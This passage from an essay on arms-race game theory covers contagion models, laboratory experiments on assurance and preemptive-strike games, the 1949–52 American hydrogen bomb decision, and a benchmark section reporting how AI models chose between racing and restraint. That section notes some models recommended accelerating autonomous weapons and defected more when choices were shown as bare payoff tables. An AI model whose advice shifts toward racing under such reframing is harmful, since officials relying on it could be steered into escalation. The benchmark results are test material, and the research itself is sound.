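Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1.5 and μ is 0.05. Even a government with the highest cost would lose only 1 by building the weapon, compared with 1.5 by falling behind, so every government does best to race if its rival races. Racing is a dominant strategy only for the 5% of governments with costs below 0.05, which would race even if they were certain their rival would restrain. The other 95% prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

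A government with a cost of 0.1 would prefer restraint if its rival also showed restraint, but there is a 5% chance that the rival is one of those that always race. Restraint therefore has an expected loss of 0.075, which is 5% of 1.5. Racing costs 0.1 but has a 95% chance of bringing the gain of 0.05, so the government races because its expected loss is smaller, at 0.0525.

A government that expects its rival to race with probability q will race if its own cost is below μ + q(d − μ). When q is 5%, this cutoff is about 0.12, so 12% of governments race. But every government can do this calculation, so each now has to allow for a 12% chance that its rival will race, which raises the cutoff again.

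| Chance that the rival races | A government races if its cost is below | Share of governments that race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 12% |
| 12% | 0.23 | 23% |
| 23% | 0.38 | 38% |
| 38% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.92 | 92% |
| 92% | 1.39 | 100% |

Each row is a step in the reasoning both governments go through before they choose, and nobody builds anything until that reasoning is finished. The only equilibrium is a race, even though the chance that both governments prefer mutual restraint is about 90% (95% of 95%).

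Racing spreads because governments differ in how sure they must be of a rival's restraint before they will hold back themselves. A government with a cost of 0.1 needs to be 97% sure, while one with a cost of 1 needs to be only 34% sure. The governments that need the most assurance give up restraint first, which makes the others less sure that their rivals will hold back.

Making determined racers rarer does not prevent the race in this example. If only one government in a thousand would always race, the argument still ends with 100% of governments racing, but takes sixteen steps instead of seven. Real officials may not reason that far, and if both sides stopped at the third row, only 23% of governments would race. But an official who starts by expecting the worst reaches the last row at once.

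Baliga and Sjöström call the general requirement the multiplier condition:

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

Here F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. If a government with cost c expects every government with a lower cost to race, its expected loss from restraint is F(c)d. Under the condition, this loss is always at least as large as the cost of racing, and the small gain μ then makes racing the better choice. This is true at every cost, so racing spreads to every government. In the example, F(c) is c and the expected loss is 1.5c, which is never less than c.

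Disagreement about danger can have the same effect as differences in cost. Suppose that, with RAND's payoffs, each government has a private estimate of the danger, and every value between 10 and 40 is equally likely. The 20% of governments with estimates below 16 always race. Given a 20% chance that the rival races, governments with estimates below 20 race too, which raises the share to 33%. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 47%, 67% and then 100%. If the estimates run from 10 to 60 instead, the share starts at 12% and stops at 20%. Everyone racing is still an equilibrium in that case, but no longer the only one. A moderately worried government can therefore hold back because its rival might be extremely worried.

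### What stops the spread

Racing spreads this way only if there are no large gaps between governments' costs, so that each government that joins can draw in the next most reluctant one. Suppose 5% of governments have costs below 0.05, as before, but all the others have costs of at least 0.5. A 5% chance of meeting a racer raises the cutoff only to 0.12. No government has a cost between 0.05 and 0.12, so the share that races stays at 5%.

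This explains why *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997), did not find the same contagion. Kydd's states are either greedy or security-seeking, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that the security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. A continuous range of types seems more realistic, since leaders differ by degrees in their scruples and budgets. But contagion also requires enough governments near the eager end of that range, and Baliga and Sjöström show that the multiplier condition fails if both sides are nearly certain of each other's costs.

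Even small doubts can cause a race when they concern something that affects both sides, such as how dangerous a technology is. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes an earlier result by the economists Carlsson and van Damme, in which each player sees the true payoffs with a slight error. As the errors shrink towards zero, both players choose whatever would be best against a rival equally likely to race or restrain. They race if the danger is 30, because the assurance threshold is then just above one half, but choose restraint if the danger is 33. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that real rivals often know each other's payoffs this precisely.

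Governments that would never race also slow the spread of racing. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) includes governments that would rather fall behind than pay for the weapon. With the same values of d and μ, and costs distributed evenly from 0 to 1.6, about 6% of governments would never race, and racing stops spreading at 33% of governments. If costs range up to 2, a quarter would never race, and racing stops at 9%. A few governments that would never race can therefore change the outcome as much as a few that always would. It is unclear whether any government would still decline to compete while a rival gained a decisive advantage.

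Racing also fails to spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows the second government's cost, and it is above 0.12. The first government may still be one of the 5% that always race, but the second can tolerate that risk. The first government knows this, so it has no need to race in self-defence, and the second knows that it knows. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium unless the first government is one of the 5%. In the example, 88% of governments have a cost this high. Only one side needs to reveal its preferences, provided the other believes what it sees. Baliga and Sjöström find that even unverified messages can sometimes stop racing from spreading.

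### Rivals who choose again and again

So far, each government has chosen only once. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, lets them choose repeatedly. A government then has a reason to wait, because racing now may provoke a race that would not otherwise have happened, and it would have to live with the result.

In Balsgaard's equilibrium, states that restrain in the first round keep doing so until somebody races. After that, every state races permanently, except those that would never race. Suppose that a state loses between 0 and 1 by racing, with these losses spread evenly across states. It loses 0.8 by falling behind and gains 0.2 by racing alone, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the states chose only once, half would race. With repeated choices, only about 6% race in the first round, even though racing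 would be a dominant strategy for 20% in a single-round game.

Abstainers, the states that would never race, make racing more common in the repeated game because an aggressive state is more likely to face a rival that will not respond. If the loss from falling behind drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of abstainers rises from 20% to 30%. The share of states that race then rises from about 6% to about 8% in the repeated game, whereas it falls from 50% to 40% in the single-round game. Balsgaard concludes that a state should show restraint only if its rivals do.

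Balsgaard assumes that some states never race. The 2004 model rules out such states, but repetition can support restraint without them. With repetition, the same strategy would be an equilibrium in the example with d at 1.5 and μ at 0.05, and fewer than 1% of governments would race, instead of all of them. All-out racing would also be an equilibrium, so the rivals would still need to expect restraint from each other at the start.

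Balsgaard cites the slow spread of nuclear weapons as evidence. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. The fear of provoking rivals is one plausible reason. Others have credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics, and we can't tell from the number of nuclear powers which explanation is right.

Repeated play is a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive. A state that falls behind in Balsgaard's model suffers for one round and then catches up. If it might never catch up, it cannot threaten to retaliate later, and the situation is closer to a game played once. Repeated play also helps only if each side can see what the other did in the last round.

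### When fear makes a rival back down

The spread of racing depends on racing being the best reply to a rival that races. In the game of Chicken, a second racer adds so much danger that restraint is the better reply. If one racer creates a danger of 10 and two create a danger of 30, a country that races gains 6 compared with restraining if its rival restrains, and loses 4 if its rival races. It should race only if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to restrain.

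Fear spreads in these games too, but it pushes governments in different directions. The weakest governments back down because they might face a determined racer. Tougher ones expect this and race, which makes more of the weak ones back down. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by fear".

A reputation for hostility helps a government in Chicken, because the milder side gives way, but in an assurance game it makes the milder side more willing to race. Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which two governments turn out to be equally hostile, but only the one with the milder reputation is aggressive, because it feels more threatened. A government that cultivates a fearsome image can therefore provoke a race if it mistakes an assurance game for Chicken.

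### The prophecy and its proof

Before the Peloponnesian War, envoys from the city of Corcyra asked Athens for help against Corinth, an ally of Sparta. In Baliga and Sjöström's retelling of Thucydides, the argument that persuaded Athens was that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Meanwhile, Corinth's envoys criticized the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Each side became convinced that war was imminent and wanted to move first, and when war came, both sets of envoys could say they had been right.

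The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his imaginary example from 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, which frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Another of his examples is an arms race. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring about the war.

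Merton remarked that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". A depositor who believed the rumour can point to the bank's locked doors. Similarly, when Alder builds and Birch builds too, Alder's directors can say they always knew Birch would. But to say that their own decision made no difference, they need to believe that Birch would have built anyway, and Birch's building in response to Alder's is very little evidence of that.

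The prophecy can start with a true belief, although Merton's definition requires a false one. If each board expects from the start that the other will build, both are already right. That makes the belief harder to dislodge, because neither board ever finds itself wrong.

Merton thought that such a circle breaks only when people give up the assumption that started it, which they seldom do just because someone tells them the truth. One party cannot break it alone either, because whoever stops first ends up worse off. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls such an equilibrium a "social pathology." He thinks the cure requires a leader whom both players accept and who can change both sets of expectations at once, but rival states rarely have one.

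### Was the rival always going to build?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is determined to race and a 70% chance that the rival is merely afraid. The government starts building, and then the rival does too. A determined rival would certainly have built. If a frightened one had a 90% chance of building in response, the government should raise its estimate that the rival is determined only from 30% to 32%.

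But perhaps the government thinks its own programme is so obviously defensive that it would alarm a peaceful neighbour only one time in ten. It will then put the chance that the rival is determined at 81%. In RAND's example, a government will restrain itself only if it sees at least a 53% chance that the rival will too. A government that puts the chance of a determined rival at 32% could still restrain itself if it could count on a frightened rival to do the same, but at 81% it will race.

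It is easy to mistake a rival's fear for aggression. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 1999 report that Indians often said "Pakistan understands" that India had no hostile designs on it, while many Pakistanis thought a major Indian attack could threaten Pakistan's survival. An Indian who believed that Pakistan felt safe would naturally see Pakistani weapons as a sign of aggression.

But Kydd shows that a build-up can rationally increase fear even when nobody is biased. A greedy state is more likely to build than one that only wants security, so building is some evidence of greed. If a frightened rival in the example would build only half the time, a build-up should raise the probability that the rival is greedy from 30% to 46%, just below the point at which the government should race.

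Jervis contrasted two explanations for why a rival arms. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, and will become more afraid if its opponent arms too. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand, knows that its opponent is no threat, and sees concessions as weakness, so only strength will hold it back. Reassurance is the right response in the first case and firmness in the second, so a state that misjudges its rival will either embolden an expansionist or frighten a state that was already arming out of fear.

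The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, says that people often see the First World War as an unwanted spiral and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. The first example is disputed, because, as Kydd notes, many historians find aggressive motives among the continental powers before 1914.

Hitler's example also shows that a determined rival may pretend to be a frightened one. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British worried that they could not easily judge Germany's true strength, but thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk. He later broke the agreement.

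A government cannot use the contagion result to decide which reading is right, because the model assumes from the outset that mistrust is the likely cause of conflict, as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge. Merton's essay suggests a way to tell the two apart, which is to see whether the behaviour stops when the treatment that may have provoked it stops. White trade unionists in the United States defended keeping Black workers out of their unions by pointing out that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that exclusion had left these workers with few other jobs, and that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted them.

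For a rival's weapons programme, the corresponding evidence is whether it began before one's own and whether it slows when one's own does. A government that never slows down will not get the second kind of evidence, but slowing down to get it is risky. In RAND's example, a country that holds back and then finds that its rival was determined all along ends up with 14, when it could have had 30.

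## Do people and AI models race when placed in these games?

Researchers can't make a government slow down to see whether its rival follows, but they can put people in a game with the same structure and pay them according to the result. Because they set the payoffs, they also know whether a player has an independent reason to race.

### Pairs and crowds

In 1990 Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment with 107 students, which Crawford (1991) reviews in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. It was an assurance game with degrees of restraint. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another, and their pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody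 else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

For a student deciding between 7 and 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it too. That means being 50% sure of one partner in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the other 15 students in a group of 16.

In the large groups, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing 1. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that choosing a high number carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. When the original payoffs returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds, so cooperating while it was safe had not given them lasting confidence in one another.

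Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Having only one rival was therefore not enough to produce a trend towards 7, and keeping the same rival helped.

This is more encouraging for two superpowers than for ten AI companies. But a student in a fixed pair could choose 7 to show willingness, lose 60 cents if the partner chose 1, and try again. A country that expects one mistake to leave it permanently behind has no such low-risk way to start.

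### What messages changed

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested whether letting players announce their plans helps. The announcements were cheap talk, meaning messages that didn't affect anyone's points and weren't binding. In one of their games, two players got 1,000 points each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. The cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so the assurance threshold was 80%.

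*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports that no pair reached the better result without messages. Pairs reached it 53% of the time when one player could send a message and 90% of the time when both could.

A promise is easier to believe in this game than in a race, because a player who plans to take the 800 points gains nothing by misleading the other. A country that plans to race would like its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to mislead. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) gave players a similar reason by making the cautious choice worth 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. Players then promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, which was still more than the 19% without messages.

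Charness had more success with 162 participants in Barcelona, mostly students. Two players who cooperated got 90 each, and two cautious players got 70 each. If only one cooperated, the cautious player got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Both players cooperated 19% of the time without messages and 86% of the time when one of them could send a message before choosing. But when senders had to choose before writing their message, and receivers knew this, a promise to cooperate led to mutual cooperation only 46% of the time.

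Messages may have worked better in Barcelona partly because deception was less rewarding there. A cautious player gained only 10 points, out of a possible 90, if the other player cooperated, compared with 200 out of 1,000 in the game that Clark and colleagues used. In RAND's example with a danger of 30, a country that races gains 16 out of a possible 60 if its rival holds back, a larger share than in either experiment.

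Charness also tried messages in a prisoner's dilemma, where betraying a cooperative partner paid 120 instead of 90. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were to defect. To judge a rival's promise, a government therefore first needs to know whether the rival thinks it would gain by betraying a cooperative partner.

### Striking first out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which attacking could benefit a player only by preventing an attack from the other. Two players started with 1,500 yen each and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen and cost the other player 1,000 yen, and the other player could not retaliate. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

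Almost half the players attacked. In another version, only one of the two players could attack, so that player had nothing to fear, and just one person in 26 attacked. Nearly all the attackers in the original game therefore seem to have attacked only because they feared the other player might.

Their fear was also reasonable. If both players are equally fast, attacking becomes the better choice once the other player is more than 18% likely to attack, and almost half of the players did attack. Like the depositors in Merton's bank, players who attacked out of fear helped make the others' fear correct.

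Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University and made an attack less damaging. Players started with 1,000 yen, and a player who was attacked lost 500. With these amounts, attacking is the better choice only if the other player is more than 33% likely to attack. Only 19% attacked, so the players who held back had judged the odds correctly.

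Students were equally likely to attack whether or not their opponent belonged to their own group, but the groups were based only on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Real rivals have histories that might well affect how likely they are to attack.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), players accumulated money over many rounds and could strike in any of them. A victim lost everything earned so far and most future earnings, and could never strike back. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80% of players struck. The 2014 study found that players strongly feared pure nastiness in others, though it found none, and that they were less hostile where they trusted each other.

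Abbink and colleagues then added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could spend one dollar on a "rocket", which the instructions called a token. A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. It ruined both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if he had fewer. Rockets earned nothing and a strike cost money, so two players who cared only about money, and were sure the other did too, would have bought no rockets and launched no strikes.

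When one player started half a rocket ahead, the players could never be equal, and strikes became far more common. This counts against Aschenbrenner's view that a close race is the most dangerous kind, at least if a lead in AI would let the leader disable its rival, as he thinks it might. Strikes became much rarer when players could not see each other's rockets, because an attacker could no longer be sure of being ahead, but players did not buy significantly fewer rockets. Trade between the players also made strikes less likely, but it did not necessarily end the arms race.

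### Does racing spread as the theory predicts?

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a few governments that always race can lead all the others to race. In the experiment, 160 students at the University of Birmingham each played once against an anonymous partner, choosing either "X", which stood for building a weapon, or "Y", which stood for holding back.

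If both players held back, each got 14 points, at 50 pence a point. A player who held back while the other built lost 11 points. Building cost points too, but gained a player 5 if the other held back. The cost was 3 points for the 10% of players Khan calls "aggressive", who did better by building whatever the other player did. It was 5.1 for the 40% who were "fairly aggressive", who had to be 98% sure the other would hold back before it made sense to do the same. It was 9 for the "normal" half, who had to be only 33% sure. Players knew these proportions but not the type of the person they faced.

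Here racing can be limited to half the players, because a normal player who expects everyone else to build still has a 50% chance of meeting another normal player. In a second version, Khan lowered the normal players' cost to 8, which raised their threshold to 50%. The theory then predicts that everyone will build. Khan ran both versions with and without letting players exchange free-form messages.

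| Prediction without messages | Built without messages | Built with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Racing can stop at half | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Racing spreads to everyone | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The difference between 22 and 26 could easily be chance. Khan suggests that the players did not follow the chain of reasoning far enough. That may be true, but the experiment was a weak test of its last step, because a normal player in the second version who expected all the others to build would lose about 5.5 points on average whether they built or held back.

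The evidence for the earlier steps is better. Building was the dominant strategy for only about four players in each group of 40, yet more than half of each group built when they could not communicate. Most of the builders would therefore have done better to hold back if they had been sure their partner would too, though the fairly aggressive players would have gained only 5 pence by doing so.

Messages clearly helped. Each group had about four aggressive players but only three builders, so at least one aggressive player probably held back despite being able to earn more by building. Keeping their word cost such a player only £1. A government that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking a promise would be much more tempted to break it, so these results probably overstate what messages alone could do between states.

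### From students to governments

Multiplying all the payoffs by a billion would leave the assurance thresholds unchanged for players who care only about the average result. It might still change what people do, because they would have more reason to think carefully, gather information and be afraid. Almost all the attackers in the 2013 experiment pressed the button within the first second, whereas a government usually has months to decide whether to start a weapons programme, and many officials take part in the decision.

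The result also depends on who is deciding. In the Hokkaido experiment, 30% of the men attacked but only 5% of the women, so the students' 19% average shouldn't be read as an estimate for leaders in Washington or Beijing.

It was an open question whether people with nothing to gain would attack out of fear, and some of them did. Conflict experiments with so little real-world context can therefore tell us something, although Khan reports that many critics consider them worthless. The difference between players who could be attacked and players who could not is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the exact percentages.

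A larger difference between these experiments and the AI race is that the players knew what each outcome was worth. Katzke and Futerman disagree with advocates of racing about what the outcomes of the AI race are worth. Experiments on how people behave in an assurance game therefore can't show that the United States and China are in one.

### AI models as players

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave similar choices to 15 AI models. GPT-5.1 turned entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, most of which involve conflicting interests or a need for coordination. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

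Each model played both sides. Across all the games, the models chose what was best for the two sides together 61% of the time. The table shows this rate for four of the models in the three games most relevant here.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
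| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory would suggest, usually racing in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is dominant, and usually restraining in the assurance game, where restraint is the best reply to restraint. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and three other models restrained more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game. Payoffs alone cannot explain this. Perhaps racing sounds like betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma story and like prudence in an assurance story.

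Much of the models' restraint depended on the description of the situation. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. An official who wanted a recommendation to race might therefore get one by presenting the same choice as a table of payoffs.

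Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios and tested six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, collisions rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, as models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Driving on is the best reply in Chicken, but in an assurance game, learning that the other side will hold back would be a reason to hold back too.

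The models made single decisions in invented stories, with nothing at stake for them. None of the models is newer than 2025, and their successors may choose differently. The variation between models could matter if rival governments take advice from different ones. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. In a prisoner's dilemma between a government that followed Claude Opus 4.5 and one that followed Grok 4.1 Fast, usually only the first would have held back.

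## Why was the alternative to racing passed over when the hydrogen bomb was decided?

The players in these experiments knew before they chose that both sides could hold back, and they knew what each would earn if they did. The American officials who decided in the winter of 1949–50 to develop the hydrogen bomb mostly compared two other outcomes, that only the Soviet Union would have the weapon or that both countries would. Two of their scientific advisers had proposed that neither country build it. Truman received that proposal as one sentence near the end of a memorandum, with the advisers' report as an appendix. Nobody in his government worked out how the proposal might operate.

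### Four months of argument

An atomic bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion in a form of hydrogen, and adding more fuel can make the explosion almost limitlessly larger. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one, or whether it was possible.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American and British intelligence had expected. Truman announced the news on 23 September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to "get ahead with the Super", the hydrogen bomb's name at the time. The physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon soon pressed for a crash programme too. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents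 Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

The commission asked its scientific advisers for their views. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met for a weekend at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight opposed making one. The commissioners then split three to two against developing the weapon, with Strauss in the minority.

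Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for a recommendation. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so fiercely that Acheson mostly dealt with them separately. By 19 January 1950, before the three had finished, Truman had decided that a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, "made good sense".

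On 31 January the three men brought Truman a two-page recommendation to go ahead. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". The meeting lasted seven minutes. Bundy takes this exchange from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so the wording may not be exact.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb.

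### Who would have built, and on what condition

*The United States Military Position* (1949), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that a "unilateral decision" not to develop it would not stop others from doing so. These are the two premises of "a rival will build it". Like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, the paper left out the case in which neither country builds.

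Six of the eight advisers, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that the United States didn't need one, because if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in retaliation.

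They also hoped to set an example. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow it, and Bundy remarks that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for thinking he would. But their military argument did not depend on Stalin, because if the weapon added nothing to American security, restraint was the better choice whatever he did.

The other two advisers were Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist Isidor Rabi. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" and to invite other nations to join a "solemn pledge" not to develop it. Their text does not make clear what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused, but according to the main report, which Oppenheimer signed, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

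At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Fermi recalled thinking that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). If that failed, he thought, the United States should go ahead with regret.

McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman the fullest case for building the hydrogen bomb. He was willing to give the weapon up, but only for a "just and enforceable system of control". He dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal as "a mere paper pledge".

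| | If the Soviet Union promised to restrain | If the Soviet Union raced |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, Conant and four others | Restrain | Restrain |
| Fermi and Rabi | Restrain | Race |
| McMahon | Race, unless there was enforceable control | Race |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Not discussed | Race |

Fermi and Rabi were describing an assurance game, but some of the advocates' reasons for building the bomb would still have applied if the Soviet Union had promised not to build one. The Joint Chiefs expected the weapon to make war plans more flexible and to use scarce ore more efficiently. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, held that until disarmament was universal, the American arsenal should include the most potent weapons the country could devise. That principle would have required the United States to build the bomb even if the Soviet Union had no plans for one.

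### A pledge that needed no inspectors

McMahon objected that the Soviet Union could secretly break a paper pledge. Since 1946 the United States had insisted that any agreement on atomic weapons include strict international control and inspection, and the Soviet Union had refused. Fermi and Rabi thought a ban on the hydrogen bomb could work without inspectors, because a country could not be sure it had the weapon until it had exploded one.

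The General Advisory Committee explained that only a real test would show whether a particular design worked, and that a country might need many tests. These would be hard to hide, because the weapon was attractive mainly for an explosion that could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb's. It also needed a fission bomb to ignite it, and a fission explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders. An American aircraft flying over the North Pacific had picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test within days, without any American having to enter the Soviet Union.

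McMahon had heard that fusion itself would leave no trace on distant instruments, though he conceded that the blast of a full-sized hydrogen bomb could hardly go unnoticed. A smaller test, however, might look like ordinary fission. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about that kind in August 1953. It was no more powerful than the largest American fission bomb, yet within about a week the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the test had involved fusion. Detection therefore worked better than McMahon had feared, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1949.

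He also asked what use it would be to learn that the Soviet Union nearly had the weapon if the United States was too far behind to catch up. Fermi and Rabi had already argued that the American atomic stockpile was enough for retaliation. Bundy points out that a test ban would also have allowed theoretical work to continue, so the United States would not have had to start from nothing after a violation.

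Bundy slightly overstates the case when he says that nobody presented Truman with any choice besides building as fast as possible and unilateral restraint. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the commissioners' views on 9 November. Their memorandum included the sentence about Fermi and Rabi's condition, and separately listed among its technical premises the belief that the United States could detect the first Soviet test. But nobody connected the two points to explain how the pledge might work.

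In the same memorandum, Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favoured building, made another proposal for talks. They wanted to approach the Soviet Union through secret diplomatic channels first, and to develop the weapon if that failed. Henry Smyth, who opposed building, did not want the American decision to depend on any particular Soviet act or statement. He thought a decision to hold back would be a gesture of good faith that might help new negotiations.

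Acheson also considered a pause. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), he suggested on 3 November that an 18-to-24-month moratorium might be best, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". Each country might station four observers in the other. If that was too difficult, they could do without inspection, on the theory that the Soviet Union could not finish the weapon in that time. If the pause produced no agreement, the United States would go ahead. Strauss's letter to Truman of 25 November did not mention a secret approach, and by January Acheson was drafting the recommendation to proceed.

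### A second attempt in 1952

American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in March 1951, and the government planned the first full-scale test for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organised American science during the Second World War.

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush's suggestion on 6 May that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Bush called this only an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that an agreement without inspection would undercut the American argument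 that inspection was essential.

The panel then recommended postponing the test and seeking a mutual ban. Its members argued that a successful American test would prove the weapon possible and spur the Soviet Union to match it. They also thought hydrogen bombs would favour the Soviet side, because the United States and its allies had more large cities to lose. The American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait.

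Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, replied that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviet Union would use the time to catch up and then break it. He doubted that the United States could always detect violations. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement, much as Aschenbrenner hopes that a clear American lead in AI would lead China to accept a deal. The United States tested first, but the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device nine months later, and the two countries reached no disarmament agreement in those nine months.

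The panel had few allies. William Foster, the acting secretary of defense, asked for a fresh look at the effort in a 1952 memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, because recent developments were so significant. In October Acheson and the new defense secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal, and Lovett even suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule, three days before the election of his successor.

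### Would Stalin have agreed?

Soviet scientists were studying the hydrogen bomb well before Truman's order, so his decision cannot have started the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who became one of the bomb's chief designers and later a dissident, joined the work in 1948. Bundy found no sign that Stalin's government ever hesitated.

The race might still have been stopped. American physicists first did calculations for a hydrogen bomb in 1942, and the commission already planned to have one by about 1958. Soviet scientists knew of American interest from public statements and from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Each country's early work could therefore have been a response to the other's, or to what it expected the other to do.

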